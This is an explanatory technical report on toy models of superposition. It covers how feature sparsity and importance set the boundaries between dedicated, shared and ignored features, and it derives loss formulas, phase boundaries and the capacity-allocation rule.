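# How feature sparsity and importance shape the phase diagrams of toy models of superposition

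## What is the toy model, and what do sparsity and importance mean in it?

Toy models of superposition are small neural networks that researchers train on synthetic data to study how a network stores many properties of its input, called features, in few dimensions. In a toy model, each feature is one coordinate x_i of the input. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not all orthogonal.

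Most work on the subject starts from a network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained and analysed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). After training, each feature is either dedicated (it has an orthogonal dimension to itself), shared (its direction overlaps with those of other features) or ignored (it is not represented). The paper's best-known figures are phase diagrams, which map the outcome at each combination of sparsity (how often a feature is zero) and relative importance (how heavily the experimenter weights errors in that feature).

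These results come from one choice of synthetic data. The features are independent and equally rare, and where many features differ in importance, each feature's importance is a fixed fraction of the previous one's. Properties of real text or images may well behave differently. Word frequencies, for example, fall roughly as a power of the word's rank. We need to know exactly where sparsity and importance enter the model to tell which published results hold for superposition in general and which depend on the choice of data.

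### Features as directions

Interpretability research, which studies what trained networks compute internally, often treats a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. For example, in word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". If feature i has direction W_i and takes the value x_i, the layer's hidden vector is the sum x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … over all features.

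A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually orthogonal directions. A network restricted to those could read each stored feature without error but would have to discard all other features, and there may be many. Elhage and colleagues point out that a language model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. The number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with m, so a network can store more than m features if it lets their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, in which a readout for one feature picks up part of another active feature and gives the wrong output. If features are rare, two of them seldom occur on the same input, so some of this error seldom arises.

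### The network, the loss and the data

The network takes an input x with n coordinates, compresses it to a hidden vector h with m coordinates (m smaller than n), and tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and column W_i is the direction of feature i. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Elhage and colleagues call this the ReLU output model. It compresses with W and reads out with its transpose, so it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. A positive bias b lets the output for an ignored feature equal that feature's average value, and a negative bias removes small amounts of interference before they reach the output.

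Written out for a single output, the formula is

x'_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i)

where the first term is the signal and the sum is the interference from all other features. Training minimises the squared error with a weight I_i on each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance. The data coordinate x_i is zero with probability S_i, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The frequency is p_i = 1 − S_i.

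Sparsity is thus a property of the data, while importance is a property of the loss. The following comparison of their effects is derived here, not taken from the literature. The best constant guess for an ignored feature is its mean p_i/2, which leaves an expected loss of I_i (p_i/3 − p_i²/4). For a rare feature this is close to I_i p_i/3, so doubling either its importance or its frequency roughly doubles the loss from ignoring it. Importance and frequency affect interference differently. Importance I_i weights the error in output i on every input, including those where x_i is zero and the error comes entirely from other features. Frequency p_i determines how often feature i interferes with the others.

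The published experiments fix most of what this definition leaves open:

- Each coordinate is independent of the others. Elhage and colleagues relax this only in separate experiments on correlated features.
- All features have the same sparsity. The definition allows a different S_i for each feature, but the authors write that "in practice" they focus on S_i = S. One exception is a small experiment in which they vary the frequency of one feature out of five.
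- Where importance varies across many features, it decays geometrically. It is I_i = 0.7^i in the experiment with n = 20 and m = 5, and I_i = 0.9^i in the one with n = 80 and m = 20. A separate experiment with n = 400 and m = 30 gives every feature the same importance, I_i = 1.
- Active values are uniform between 0 and 1. In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and add that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be very natural.

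These simplifications were deliberate. The authors expected superposition in real networks to be "almost certainly non-uniform" and said they were far from a comprehensive theory of that case. Later work has changed the data. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) compares the original model, in which all features are equally frequent, with a later one in which frequencies differ. With equal frequencies, the learned directions in certain cases resemble a frame whose vectors are all at the same angle to each other. In the later model, this pattern appears only among the relatively frequent features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) keeps the network but sets all importances equal, draws active values between 0 and 2, and studies both equal and unequal frequencies.

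### Reading an outcome off the weights

After training, the experimenter can inspect W directly, and two numbers per feature are enough to classify it. The length ‖W_i‖ is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it does not. The overlap sum

Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, measures how far the other features project onto the direction of feature i. It is zero for a feature whose direction is orthogonal to all others. At 1 or above, some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as feature i itself.

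The table gives the values for some regular arrangements. The values for the shared cases are derived here by assuming that every direction has length exactly 1. An antipodal pair is two features with opposite directions in one dimension.

| Outcome for feature i | Length ‖W_i‖ | Overlap sum |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 1 | 0 |
| Shared, antipodal pair | 1 | 1 |
| Shared, triangle (three features in a plane) | 1 | 1/2 |
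| Shared, regular pentagon (five features in a plane) | 1 | 3/2 |
| Ignored | 0 | no meaning, as there is no direction |

The overlap sum squares each projection, so it has the same value whether two features point in the same direction or in opposite directions, even though these arrangements affect the output quite differently. A feature's length and overlap together give its capacity, the fraction of a dimension it occupies, which becomes useful once many unequal features compete for dimensions.

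### Why a linear model keeps only m features

Elhage and colleagues compare the network with a linear model that is identical except that it lacks the ReLU. Adapting earlier work by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli on linear networks, they write its loss as

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)²

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the first sum feature benefit, since it shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second sum is interference, which grows whenever two directions overlap, whatever the sign of the overlap. If two features share one dimension as an antipodal pair, the first sum is zero but the second is I_1 + I_2. Dropping the less important feature instead gives a loss equal to that feature's importance. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a higher loss, and the comparison does not depend on sparsity.

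When all features are independent and have the same variance, the linear model can do no better than representing the m most important features and ignoring the rest, even with shorter or differently angled directions. This report derives that result from a standard fact about matrices. Because WᵀW has rank at most m, minimising the weighted error amounts to approximating a diagonal matrix with entries √I_i by a matrix of rank at most m, and no approximation beats keeping the m largest entries and setting the others to zero. The common variance only multiplies the total error, which agrees with the authors' remark that the linear solution does not depend on the sparsity level.

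This result depends on the choice of data. If features differ in frequency, the entries become √(I_i Var(x_i)), and the linear model keeps the m features with the largest product of importance and variance. It can then drop an important but very rare feature and keep a less important, common one. The usual statement that a linear model keeps "the most important features" holds in the published experiments because every feature there has the same sparsity.

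Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) quantify what the ReLU adds in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They store two independent features, each either 0 or 1, as an antipodal pair. The best linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, but the share a ReLU readout explains approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

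### The loss when one feature is active

To see where the advantage comes from, Elhage and colleagues sort the inputs by the number of active features. With a common sparsity S the expected loss is

L = (1−S)^n L_n + … + (1−S) S^(n−1) L_1 + S^n L_0

where L_k collects the loss on inputs with exactly k active features. As S approaches 1, the last two terms dominate. L_0 is the loss on the empty input and merely penalises positive biases. The informative term is L_1, which takes a simple form if the one active feature has the value 1:

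Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)²

The two sums are again feature benefit and interference. In the interference sum, feature i is active and feature j is not, so the correct output for j is zero. With zero bias, a positive overlap between the two features' directions produces a false positive output, which increases the loss. A negative overlap produces a negative number, which the ReLU turns into the correct zero, so negative interference adds no loss as long as only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias can also push the outputs from small positive overlaps below zero, although it reduces the true signal.

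For example, an antipodal pair with W = [1, −1] and zero bias maps the input (0.8, 0) to a hidden value of 0.8. The outputs are ReLU(0.8) and ReLU(−0.8), so the network restores the input exactly. The input (0.8, 0.5) gives a hidden value of 0.3 and an output of (0.3, 0), so both features are wrong by 0.5. Errors occur only when both features are active, which happens on a fraction p² of inputs if the features are independent and each has frequency p. Shi and colleagues give a similar example with three directions at 120° in a plane. Recovery is exact when one feature is active, but if all three are active with equal values, the directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

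The one-active-feature loss is a better guide when p is smaller. With twenty independent features, inputs with a single active feature make up 31% of all non-empty inputs at p = 0.1, about 91% at p = 0.01 and 99% at p = 0.001 (calculated for this report). In the middle of the experiments' range, where outcomes change most, inputs with two or more active features are therefore too common to neglect their contribution to the loss.

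The factor (1−S) S^(n−1) multiplies all of L_1 only because equal sparsity makes every feature equally likely to be the active one. With unequal frequencies (derived here), each term in which feature i is active has its own weight, proportional to p_i/(1−p_i). The loss from an overlap then depends on both the frequency of the active feature and the importance of the feature it interferes with.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

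The experiment that shows all three outcomes together has n = 20, m = 5 and I_i = 0.7^i. In it, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model and several ReLU models, each at a different sparsity. An interactive reimplementation, *Toy Model of Superposition*, offers seven frequencies, from 1 down to 0.001, for the same settings.

The linear model always keeps the five most important features. At full density, where every feature is active on every input, the ReLU model does the same. WᵀW is then the identity matrix for these five features and zero elsewhere. The biases are zero for these five features and equal to the expected value for the ignored ones. Importance falls so quickly that the fifteen ignored features account for about 17% of the total importance (derived here), so the remaining loss is about 17% of the loss of a network that stored nothing.

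As sparsity rises, the less important features begin to share dimensions in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones at first keep their own. With further sparsity, sharing gradually spreads to the most important features as well. The loss weights plausibly explain this order. If the most important feature has importance 1, the fifth has importance 0.24 and the sixth 0.17. Placing the sixth feature opposite the first instead of the fifth would bring the same gain, but it would expose an output with weight 1 instead of 0.24 to occasional errors.

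At high sparsity all features are in superposition, and Elhage and colleagues report that positive interference and negative biases now appear. Some positive interference is unavoidable because at most 2m non-zero directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps. Once the network represents more than ten features in five dimensions, at least one pair must overlap positively, and the network needs negative biases to suppress the resulting noise. A smaller example in the same paper, with five features of varying importance in two dimensions, fits this limit. With dense features, the network represents two. At 80% sparsity, it represents the four most important as two antipodal pairs and ignores the fifth. At 90%, it represents all five as a pentagon, in which neighbouring directions overlap positively.

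With n = 80, m = 20 and I_i = 0.9^i, "Toy Models of Superposition" reports essentially a rescaled version of the same picture. This supports the claim that the pattern does not depend on the exact size of the network, but the experiment tests little variation in the data. Importance still decays geometrically, and the slower rate compensates for the larger number of features. The first feature beyond the width has 0.17 of the top feature's importance in the small model and 0.12 in the large one. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced these basic results in comments published with the paper. Their replications make a coding error unlikely, though they too followed the original description of the data.

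A network can ignore some features even when all of them are equally important. Guo and colleagues trained the same network on 10,000 features with equal importance and equal frequency. At small widths, the features still separated into a group with directions of appreciable length and a group with lengths near zero, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. In the twenty-feature experiment, the geometric importances determine which features lose their dimension first and which keep it longest.

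The experiment is less suited to explaining why a particular feature changes from one outcome to another at a given sparsity, because many features change at once and, as Elhage and colleagues note, they may interact. So they turned to a network with two features and one dimension, where they could vary one feature's importance relative to the other's and calculate the losses of the competing solutions exactly.

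## Where do the boundaries between dedicated, shared and ignored features come from?

With two features and one dimension, the weight matrix consists of two numbers, W_1 and W_2, and at most one feature can have the dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the importance of the second or "extra" feature, written r here, from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the sparsity common to both features. The paper gives the sparsity range as "from 1.0 to 0.01", which only makes sense if these numbers are the frequency p = 1 − S. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. They then plotted whether the extra feature was ignored, shared or dedicated.

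Beside this diagram they put a theoretical one, which involves no training. It compares three fixed settings of the weights:

- W = [1, 0] gives the first feature the dimension and ignores the second.
- W = [0, 1] gives the second feature the dimension and ignores the first.
- W = [1, −1] stores both as an antipodal pair.

The expected loss of each setting depends only on p and r, and the theoretical diagram shows which of the three settings has the lowest loss at each point. In both diagrams, sharing occurs only when features are sparse enough, and the required sparsity depends on r. The paper leaves the formulas to an accompanying notebook, so the derivation below is this report's own, based on the model's definitions.

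### The boundary at equal frequency

Suppose first that r is at most 1, so that a network that drops a feature should drop the second.

**Cost of ignoring.** With W = [1, 0], the first output reproduces x_1 exactly, and the bias sets the second output to the mean of x_2. The remaining error is the variance of x_2, which gives the same loss as for any ignored feature, here with importance r:

L_ignore = r(p/3 − p²/4)

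Guo and colleagues give a general formula for the loss from an unrepresented feature, in terms of the mean and variance of the feature's values when it is active. For values uniform on [0, 1], the formula reduces to the same expression.

**Cost of sharing.** With W = [1, −1] and zero bias, errors occur only on the fraction p² of inputs where both features are active. As in the earlier numerical example, both outputs are then wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two independent uniform values averages 1/6, so

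L_share = p²(1 + r)/6

**Comparison.** Sharing wins when L_share is below L_ignore. Dividing both sides by p and multiplying by 12 gives

2p(1 + r) < 4r − 3rp

p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

At equal importance the boundary is p = 4/7, or about 0.57. At r = 0.1 it is 0.16. If r is greater than 1, the feature to drop is the first one, and the same steps give p < 4/(5 + 2r). This is the previous formula with r replaced by 1/r, so the diagram is symmetric about r = 1 on a logarithmic importance axis. The three regions meet at r = 1 and p = 4/7. At higher frequencies, the model ignores the extra feature if r < 1 and gives it a dedicated dimension if r > 1.

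When r is small, the boundary is close to p = 2r, because storing the extra feature reduces the loss by about rp/3 but adds about p²/6 through interference, nearly all of it from error in the first feature, which has importance 1. An extra feature with a hundredth of the first feature's importance should therefore share the dimension only if the features are active on less than about 2% of inputs. If the two features had different frequencies, the reduction would scale with p_2 and the interference would scale with p_1p_2, so a single frequency axis could no longer describe the boundary.

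### What "phase change" means here

Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" to mean a discontinuous change in the best solution. They distinguish this from the technical sense in physics, where a discontinuity arises in the limit of an infinitely large system. Their network has two weights, so it involves no such limit.

The discontinuity in the theoretical diagram comes from two loss curves crossing. At r = 0.5, for example, they cross at p = 4/9, where ignoring and sharing both have a loss of about 0.049. Because the curves have different slopes there, the slope of the lowest achievable loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 as p increases through 4/9. W_2 jumps from −1 to 0 at the same point. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls the change first-order because the lowest loss is continuous but its first derivative is not.

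The theoretical diagram cannot show on its own that the best weights of the real network jump, because the calculation allows only three fixed settings, so the best setting can only change by a jump. The evidence has to come from trained networks, or from the loss at every possible pair of weights. Elhage and colleagues observed abrupt changes in their trained networks, though with a blurry region around the point where the three outcomes meet.

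A phase transition in a toy model need not be of this kind. Guo and colleagues increase the width instead of varying importance, and find that the fraction of features represented rises continuously until it reaches 1. Their transition is strictly sharp only in the limit of many features and dimensions. This is the technical sense of "phase transition" that Elhage and colleagues set aside.

### How far modelling details move the line

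The bias affects the boundary because it makes ignoring a feature cheaper. Without a bias, the second output under W = [1, 0] is always zero, and the loss from ignoring rises to rp/3. The loss of the antipodal pair stays the same, as its bias was already zero. Sharing then beats ignoring when

p < 2r/(1 + r)

At r = 1 this allows sharing at every frequency below 1, instead of only below 0.57.

The boundary also depends on the distribution of active values. Shi and colleagues make the same comparison for two equally important features that are either 0 or 1. They always read a dropped feature as zero, which gives a loss of p, while the antipodal pair gives 2p², so sharing has the lower loss below p = 1/2. They note that predicting the dropped feature's mean would do better than predicting zero. With that change, the loss from dropping becomes p(1 − p) and the boundary falls to 1/3, or r/(1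 + 2r) for general r. Sharing works less well for these on/off features than for uniformly distributed ones because two active on/off features always cancel completely, whereas with uniform values part of the larger one survives.

The table gives the frequency below which sharing beats ignoring under each set of assumptions, all calculated here.

| Importance r of the extra feature | Uniform values, with bias | Uniform values, no bias | On/off values, with bias |
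|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The bias makes little difference when the extra feature is unimportant, because the boundary then lies at low frequencies, where a feature's mean is close to zero. The value distribution still changes the boundary by a factor of two.

Even the formula with a bias is approximate, because a trained network can adjust its biases and the lengths of its directions. For example, a positive bias of about 0.11 on each output of the antipodal pair reduces some of the errors that occur when both features are active. At r = 1 and p = 4/7, this lowers the pair's loss by about 12%. If the loss from ignoring a feature stayed the same, such biases would move the boundary at equal importance from 0.57 to about 0.63. At r = 0.1 and p = 0.16, the same adjustment lowers the loss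 by less than 1%. The formula is therefore more reliable for rare features of unequal importance than near the point where the three regions meet.

A penalty on large weights moves the boundaries of the phase diagram and adds a fourth outcome. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* repeats the two-feature experiment without a bias and adds λ(W_1² + W_2²) to the loss. As λ grows, the region in which features share the dimension shrinks, and a region in which both weights are zero appears at high sparsity. The post's theoretical diagrams agree only roughly with those from trained models.

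The fourth outcome arises because the penalty is 2λ for an antipodal pair and λ for a single stored feature, while the benefit of storing a feature shrinks as the feature becomes rarer. With r = 1 and λ = 0.05, storing nothing is optimal below p = 0.15, and an antipodal pair is better than a single stored feature only above about p = 0.18. Without the penalty, extreme sparsity always favours sharing over ignoring.

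### McGrath's exact calculation

The bias-free boundary in the table also depends on the list of candidates. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, calculated the expected loss of the bias-free network exactly for any pair of weights. He represented the inactive values as spikes of probability at zero and handled the ReLU by integrating only over inputs that make its argument positive. This gives the whole loss surface, so we can find its minima without guessing candidates.

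McGrath found a solution that the theoretical diagram had left out, in which W_1 and W_2 are both close to 1/√2. Both outputs then equal the average of x_1 and x_2, and a given activation does not identify the feature it came from. He calls this the "confused feature" regime and reports that it occurs when sparsity is low and both features are important. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could be a solution without correlated features.

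A short calculation for this report shows when averaging two features gives a lower loss than sharing antipodally or ignoring one of them. At equal importance (r = 1), the confused solution, which averages the features, has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Ignoring one feature without a bias has a loss of p/3, which is higher at every frequency. The antipodal pair has a loss of p²/3, which is higher than the confused solution's once p exceeds 4/7. So the bias-free network should share antipodally below 4/7 and average the features above it. The table's value of 1.00 is correct for the comparison between sharing and ignoring, but the antipodal pair stops being the best solution at 4/7.

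The boundary with a bias is also 4/7, which is not a coincidence. When features are active often, their typical values are well above zero. A network with a bias can use it to predict the mean of a dropped feature, and a network without one can make a similarly useful guess by letting the other feature contribute to the output. With a bias, the confused solution matches ignoring the feature at r = 1 and is worse for smaller r. Adding the new regime therefore corrects the bias-free diagram much more than the one with a bias.

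Between ignoring the second feature and averaging the two, there is a continuous family of solutions. Let W = [cos θ, sin θ], with θ between 0° and 90°. Neither ReLU then cuts anything off, and the bias-free loss (derived here) is

L(θ) = (sin²θ + r cos²θ)(p/3 − (p²/4) sin 2θ)

At θ = 0° this is the loss from ignoring the second feature, and at 45° it is the loss of the confused solution. For any positive r and p, the loss initially falls as θ increases from zero, so a bias-free network should never ignore a feature completely. At r = 0.5, the best angle increases smoothly from about 15° at p = 0.32 to about 42° at p = 1, and the antipodal pair has a lower loss than this family only below about p = 0.54, not 0.67 as in the table. At r = 0.1, the boundary hardly moves.

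McGrath likewise found that the exact minima often resemble the fixed candidates but have different weights. In part of the diagram, the minimum moves smoothly as sparsity changes, which comparing the three fixed candidates could not reveal. He attributes the blurry region around the triple point to this smooth movement. The transition between the antipodal and confused solutions, however, does appear to be discontinuous.

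It also shows a possible difficulty for the experiment, because some loss surfaces have two distinct minima. Near a phase change, the better minimum can have a much smaller basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. Trained networks may settle in the worse minimum, so the boundary observed in training may not be where the two losses are equal. For reasons like these, Shi and colleagues advise reading the published boundaries together with the feature distribution, activation function and objective that produced them.

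### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues repeated the experiment with three features and two dimensions. They gave the first two features equal importance and again varied the importance r of the extra feature, now the third, along with the sparsity common to all features. With two dimensions, the network can also give the extra feature its own dimension by having the other two share one.

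"Toy Models of Superposition" describes each candidate by the combination of features that W maps to zero. For example, W ⊥ [0, 1, 1] means that equal amounts of the second and third features cancel, so these two form an antipodal pair. The table lists the four candidates. This report derives the losses under the same assumptions as before: directions have length 1, stored features have zero bias, and the output for an ignored feature is its mean.

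| Candidate | Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| W ⊥ [0, 0, 1] | Extra feature ignored, other two dedicated | r(p/3 − p²/4) |
| W ⊥ [1, 0, 0] | One other feature ignored, extra feature dedicated | p/3 − p²/4 |
| W ⊥ [0, 1, 1] | Extra feature paired with one other | p²(1 + r)/6 |
| W ⊥ [1, 1, 0] | Other two paired, extra feature dedicated | p²/3 |

If r is below 1, the network either ignores the extra feature or pairs it with one of the others. The losses are the same as in the two-feature case, so the boundary is again p = 4r/(2 + 5r). If r is above 1, the extra feature gets a dedicated dimension at every frequency. Below p = 4/7, the other two features share a dimension, and above it the network ignores one of them.

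The right-hand half of the diagram therefore differs from the two-feature case, where even a very important extra feature has to share a dimension once the features are sparse enough. Here the two less important features can share one with each other instead. The same pattern appears in the twenty-feature experiment, where the most important features keep their own dimensions longest as sparsity increases.

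Elhage and colleagues deliberately left out a fifth candidate, W ⊥ [1, 1, 1], which puts all three features in joint superposition. If the three feature vectors have equal lengths, they point 120° apart and form an equilateral triangle. Later in the paper they call this triangle the unsurprising optimum for three equally important and equally sparse features. McGrath's result shows that a missing candidate can change a diagram, so the triangle's loss is worth calculating.

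When two features of the triangle are active, each output is too low by half of the other feature's value, or by its own value if that is smaller. The average squared error per output is 1/16, compared with 1/6 in an antipodal pair. But every pair of features in the triangle can interfere, whereas the antipodal arrangement has only one such pair. Including the inputs on which all three are active, the triangle's total loss is

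L_triangle = (2 + r)(p²/8 + p³/24)

At r = 1, the regular triangle's loss is 0.375p² + 0.125p³, while the loss for one antipodal pair and one dedicated feature is 0.333p². The triangle's loss is higher at every frequency, and at other values of r it is never lower than that of the better of the two antipodal arrangements. Leaving out the triangle therefore does not change the theoretical diagram for uniform values.

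The result is different for on/off features. At equal importance, the triangle has a loss of 1.5p² + 1.5p³ and the antipodal arrangement has a loss of 2p², so the triangle has the lower loss when p is below 1/3. When both features of an antipodal pair are on, they cancel and the network loses both, whereas the triangle's interference is more frequent but milder. Whether three equally important, rare features form a triangle or an antipodal pair with one dedicated feature can therefore depend on the distribution of their active values, which neither axis of the phase diagram shows.

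## How is space divided when many features of unequal importance compete?

The phase diagrams for two and three features come from listing the plausible arrangements and comparing their losses. This method is impractical for larger networks, because twenty features in five dimensions can form a very large number of combinations of pairs, triangles and pentagons. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) instead treat the problem as dividing a budget. Each feature receives some fraction of a dimension, the fractions cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, and the best division is the one with the lowest loss. They apply this idea to a relative of the ReLU autoencoder that is simple enough for them to write down the best division exactly.

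### Capacity as a fraction of a dimension

The capacity of feature i is

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. An ignored feature, with W_i = 0, has capacity 0 by convention. As Shi and colleagues show, this is exactly the quantity that Elhage and colleagues call dimensionality. Dividing the numerator and denominator by ‖W_i‖² relates it to the two numbers already used to classify features:

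C_i = ‖W_i‖² / (‖W_i‖² + overlap sum)

If all directions have length 1, a feature has capacity 1 when it is orthogonal to all others, 2/3 in a triangle, 1/2 in an antipodal pair and 2/5 in a regular pentagon.

Scherlis and colleagues show that for uncorrelated features with equal variance, the capacity C_i is also the squared correlation between x_i and the corresponding entry of the linear readout WᵀWx. A capacity of 1/2 therefore means that this readout accounts for half of the feature's variance. Capacity does not measure how well a ReLU readout would do, because squaring the overlaps removes their signs.

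The capacities of all features add up to at most the width m. The matrix WᵀW has rank at most m, so its n columns lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. C_i is the squared cosine of the angle between column i and the ith coordinate axis, so it cannot exceed the squared length of the projection onto the subspace of the unit vector along that axis. These squared lengths, known as leverage scores, add up over all n axes to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m. Elhage and colleagues had observed that dimensionalities add up to about the width but had not explained why. Fred Zhang, a PhD student at UC Berkeley, pointed out the connection to leverage scores in a comment published with their paper.

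Trained networks usually come close to the limit. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports 3,200 training runs of the toy model with 1,024 equally important features, widths from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The capacities added up to approximately the width. A run in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) appears to be an exception. It had 160 features in 20 dimensions at a sparsity of 0.99, and each feature had a capacity of about 0.08, for a total of only about 13.

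In the same run, capacity alone could not identify ignored features. The authors had treated a capacity below 0.1 as a sign that a feature might not be represented, and all 160 features fell below that threshold. Yet the network represented every feature, and each overlapped slightly with a great many others. The squared lengths of their directions averaged 1.40, more than the value of 1 for a cleanly dedicated feature. A low capacity indicates an ignored feature only if the feature's direction is also short.

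### The allocation rule

Suppose we know the lowest loss the network can reach for each division of capacity. The marginal gain of a feature is the rate at which this loss falls as the feature's capacity increases. Scherlis and colleagues show that at the best division, one common threshold applies to all features:

- A shared feature has a marginal gain equal to the threshold.
- A dedicated feature has a marginal gain at or above the threshold even with a full dimension, but its capacity cannot exceed 1.
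- An ignored feature has a marginal gain at or below the threshold even for the first small amount of capacity.

If two shared features had different marginal gains, moving a little capacity from the feature with the smaller gain to the one with the larger gain would lower the loss.

The argument needs two assumptions. Extra capacity must never increase the loss, and every division that respects the limits must correspond to some weight matrix. The paper proves that its definition of capacity satisfies the second assumption, since for any list of fractions between 0 and 1 that add up to m, some matrix W has exactly those capacities. The argument uses nothing else about capacity, so it would also hold for other definitions that satisfy both assumptions.

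Researchers have since applied capacity allocation outside toy models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies neurons that recur in independently trained models, and uses a capacity-allocation model with a logarithmic benefit to explain how that population changes as models grow. Because a logarithm rises ever more slowly, this model assumes diminishing returns. The paper describes deriving the same effects from training dynamics as an open task.

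### Why diminishing returns lead to sharing

Whether features share space depends on how the marginal gain changes as a feature's capacity grows. For example, two equally important features might compete for one dimension. If the marginal gain falls, the first half of the dimension reduces a feature's loss more than the second half would, so each feature should get half. If the marginal gain rises, the second half reduces the loss more, so one feature should get the whole dimension. If it stays constant, every split gives the same loss.

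The same reasoning applies to many features of unequal importance. With increasing returns to capacity, the network can always lower the loss by moving capacity from one shared feature to another, until one has none left or the other has a full dimension. It ends up with m dedicated features and ignores the rest, as the linear model does. With diminishing returns, a less important feature can have a larger marginal gain from its first small share of capacity than a more important feature has from the last part of its dimension. Sharing is then worthwhile unless the difference in importance is too large.

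### The quadratic model

Scherlis and colleagues make the rule concrete with a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares,

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons, fewer than the n features. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and the output is the total of these squares plus a bias. With n neurons, the network could give each feature its own and compute y exactly. With only m, it has to ignore some features or let several use the same neuron.

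The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The only other property of their distribution that matters is the kurtosis k, the average of x_i⁴. It is 3 for a normal distribution and larger for a variable that is usually near zero but occasionally takes extreme values. With the best bias, the expected loss is

L = (k−1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

The first sum is zero if every feature contributes to the output with the correct strength. The second measures interference. For example, a single neuron with weights 1 and −1 computes (x_1 − x_2)² = x_1² + x_2² − 2x_1x_2. If both importances are 1, the two squares are correct, but the product −2x_1x_2 is not part of the target. The paper calls such terms "hallucinated correlations", and they are non-zero only when both features are active.

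Sparsity enters through the kurtosis. The authors let each feature be zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform on an interval centred on zero. As p falls, they widen the interval so that the variance stays at 1, and the kurtosis is then

k = 9/(5p)

Rarer features therefore increase the weight on the first sum, while the weight on interference stays at 2.

At k = 3, both sums have the same weight, so the loss is twice the squared distance between WᵀW and a diagonal matrix whose entries are the importances (derived here). The same kind of matrix approximation explains the linear model, and it has the same solution, which keeps the m largest entries and sets the others to zero. Below k = 3, interference has even more relative weight, and the network again either dedicates a dimension to a feature or ignores it. Returns diminish only above k = 3.

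If active values are uniformly distributed, k exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. But a feature's kurtosis is the kurtosis of its active values divided by p, so the limit depends on how those values are distributed. If active values are always +1 or −1, their kurtosis is 1 and sharing requires p below 1/3. If they are normally distributed, sharing can be worthwhile at every frequency below 1 (both cases were calculated for this report). Shi and colleagues therefore warn against treating sparsity as a universal criterion for superposition. The limits of 0.6 and 1/3 happen to be close or equal to the equal-importance boundaries of 4/7 and 1/3 for the two-feature autoencoder with a bias, but the two models have different inputs and losses.

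The loss also shows how quickly returns diminish. With the best length for its direction, a feature with capacity C avoids the following fraction of the loss that ignoring it would cause (derived here from the paper's formulas):

(k−1)C / ((k−3)C + 2)

| Frequency p | Kurtosis k | Loss avoided with a tenth of a dimension | Loss avoided with half a dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 4% | 29% |
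| 0.6 | 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 49% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 180 | 91% | 99% |

When two equally important features share a dimension at p = 0.01, the total loss is about 2% of the loss from dropping one of them. At p = 1, sharing gives 143% of the loss from dropping one, so dropping one is better.

### The shared band and its phase diagram

Applying the allocation rule to this loss gives the capacity of every feature when k is above 3:

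C_i = clip( (k−1)v_i / ((k−3)λ) − 2/(k−3), 0, 1 )

The clip function replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The same λ applies to all features and is chosen so that the capacities add up to m. It is closely related to the threshold in the allocation rule, since every shared feature has a marginal gain of 2λ².

A feature is dedicated if its importance is above λ and ignored if its importance is below 2λ/(k−1). Features between these two thresholds are shared, and their capacity rises linearly with importance. The upper threshold is (k−1)/2 times the lower one. This ratio grows from 8.5 at p = 0.1 to 89.5 at p = 0.01, so a wider range of importances can share space when features are rarer.

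The length of each direction also depends on importance. A dedicated feature has ‖W_i‖² = v_i, which reproduces its term in the target exactly. A shared feature has ‖W_i‖² = λC_i, which is less than v_i. This shorter length reduces interference but makes the network underestimate the feature's contribution.

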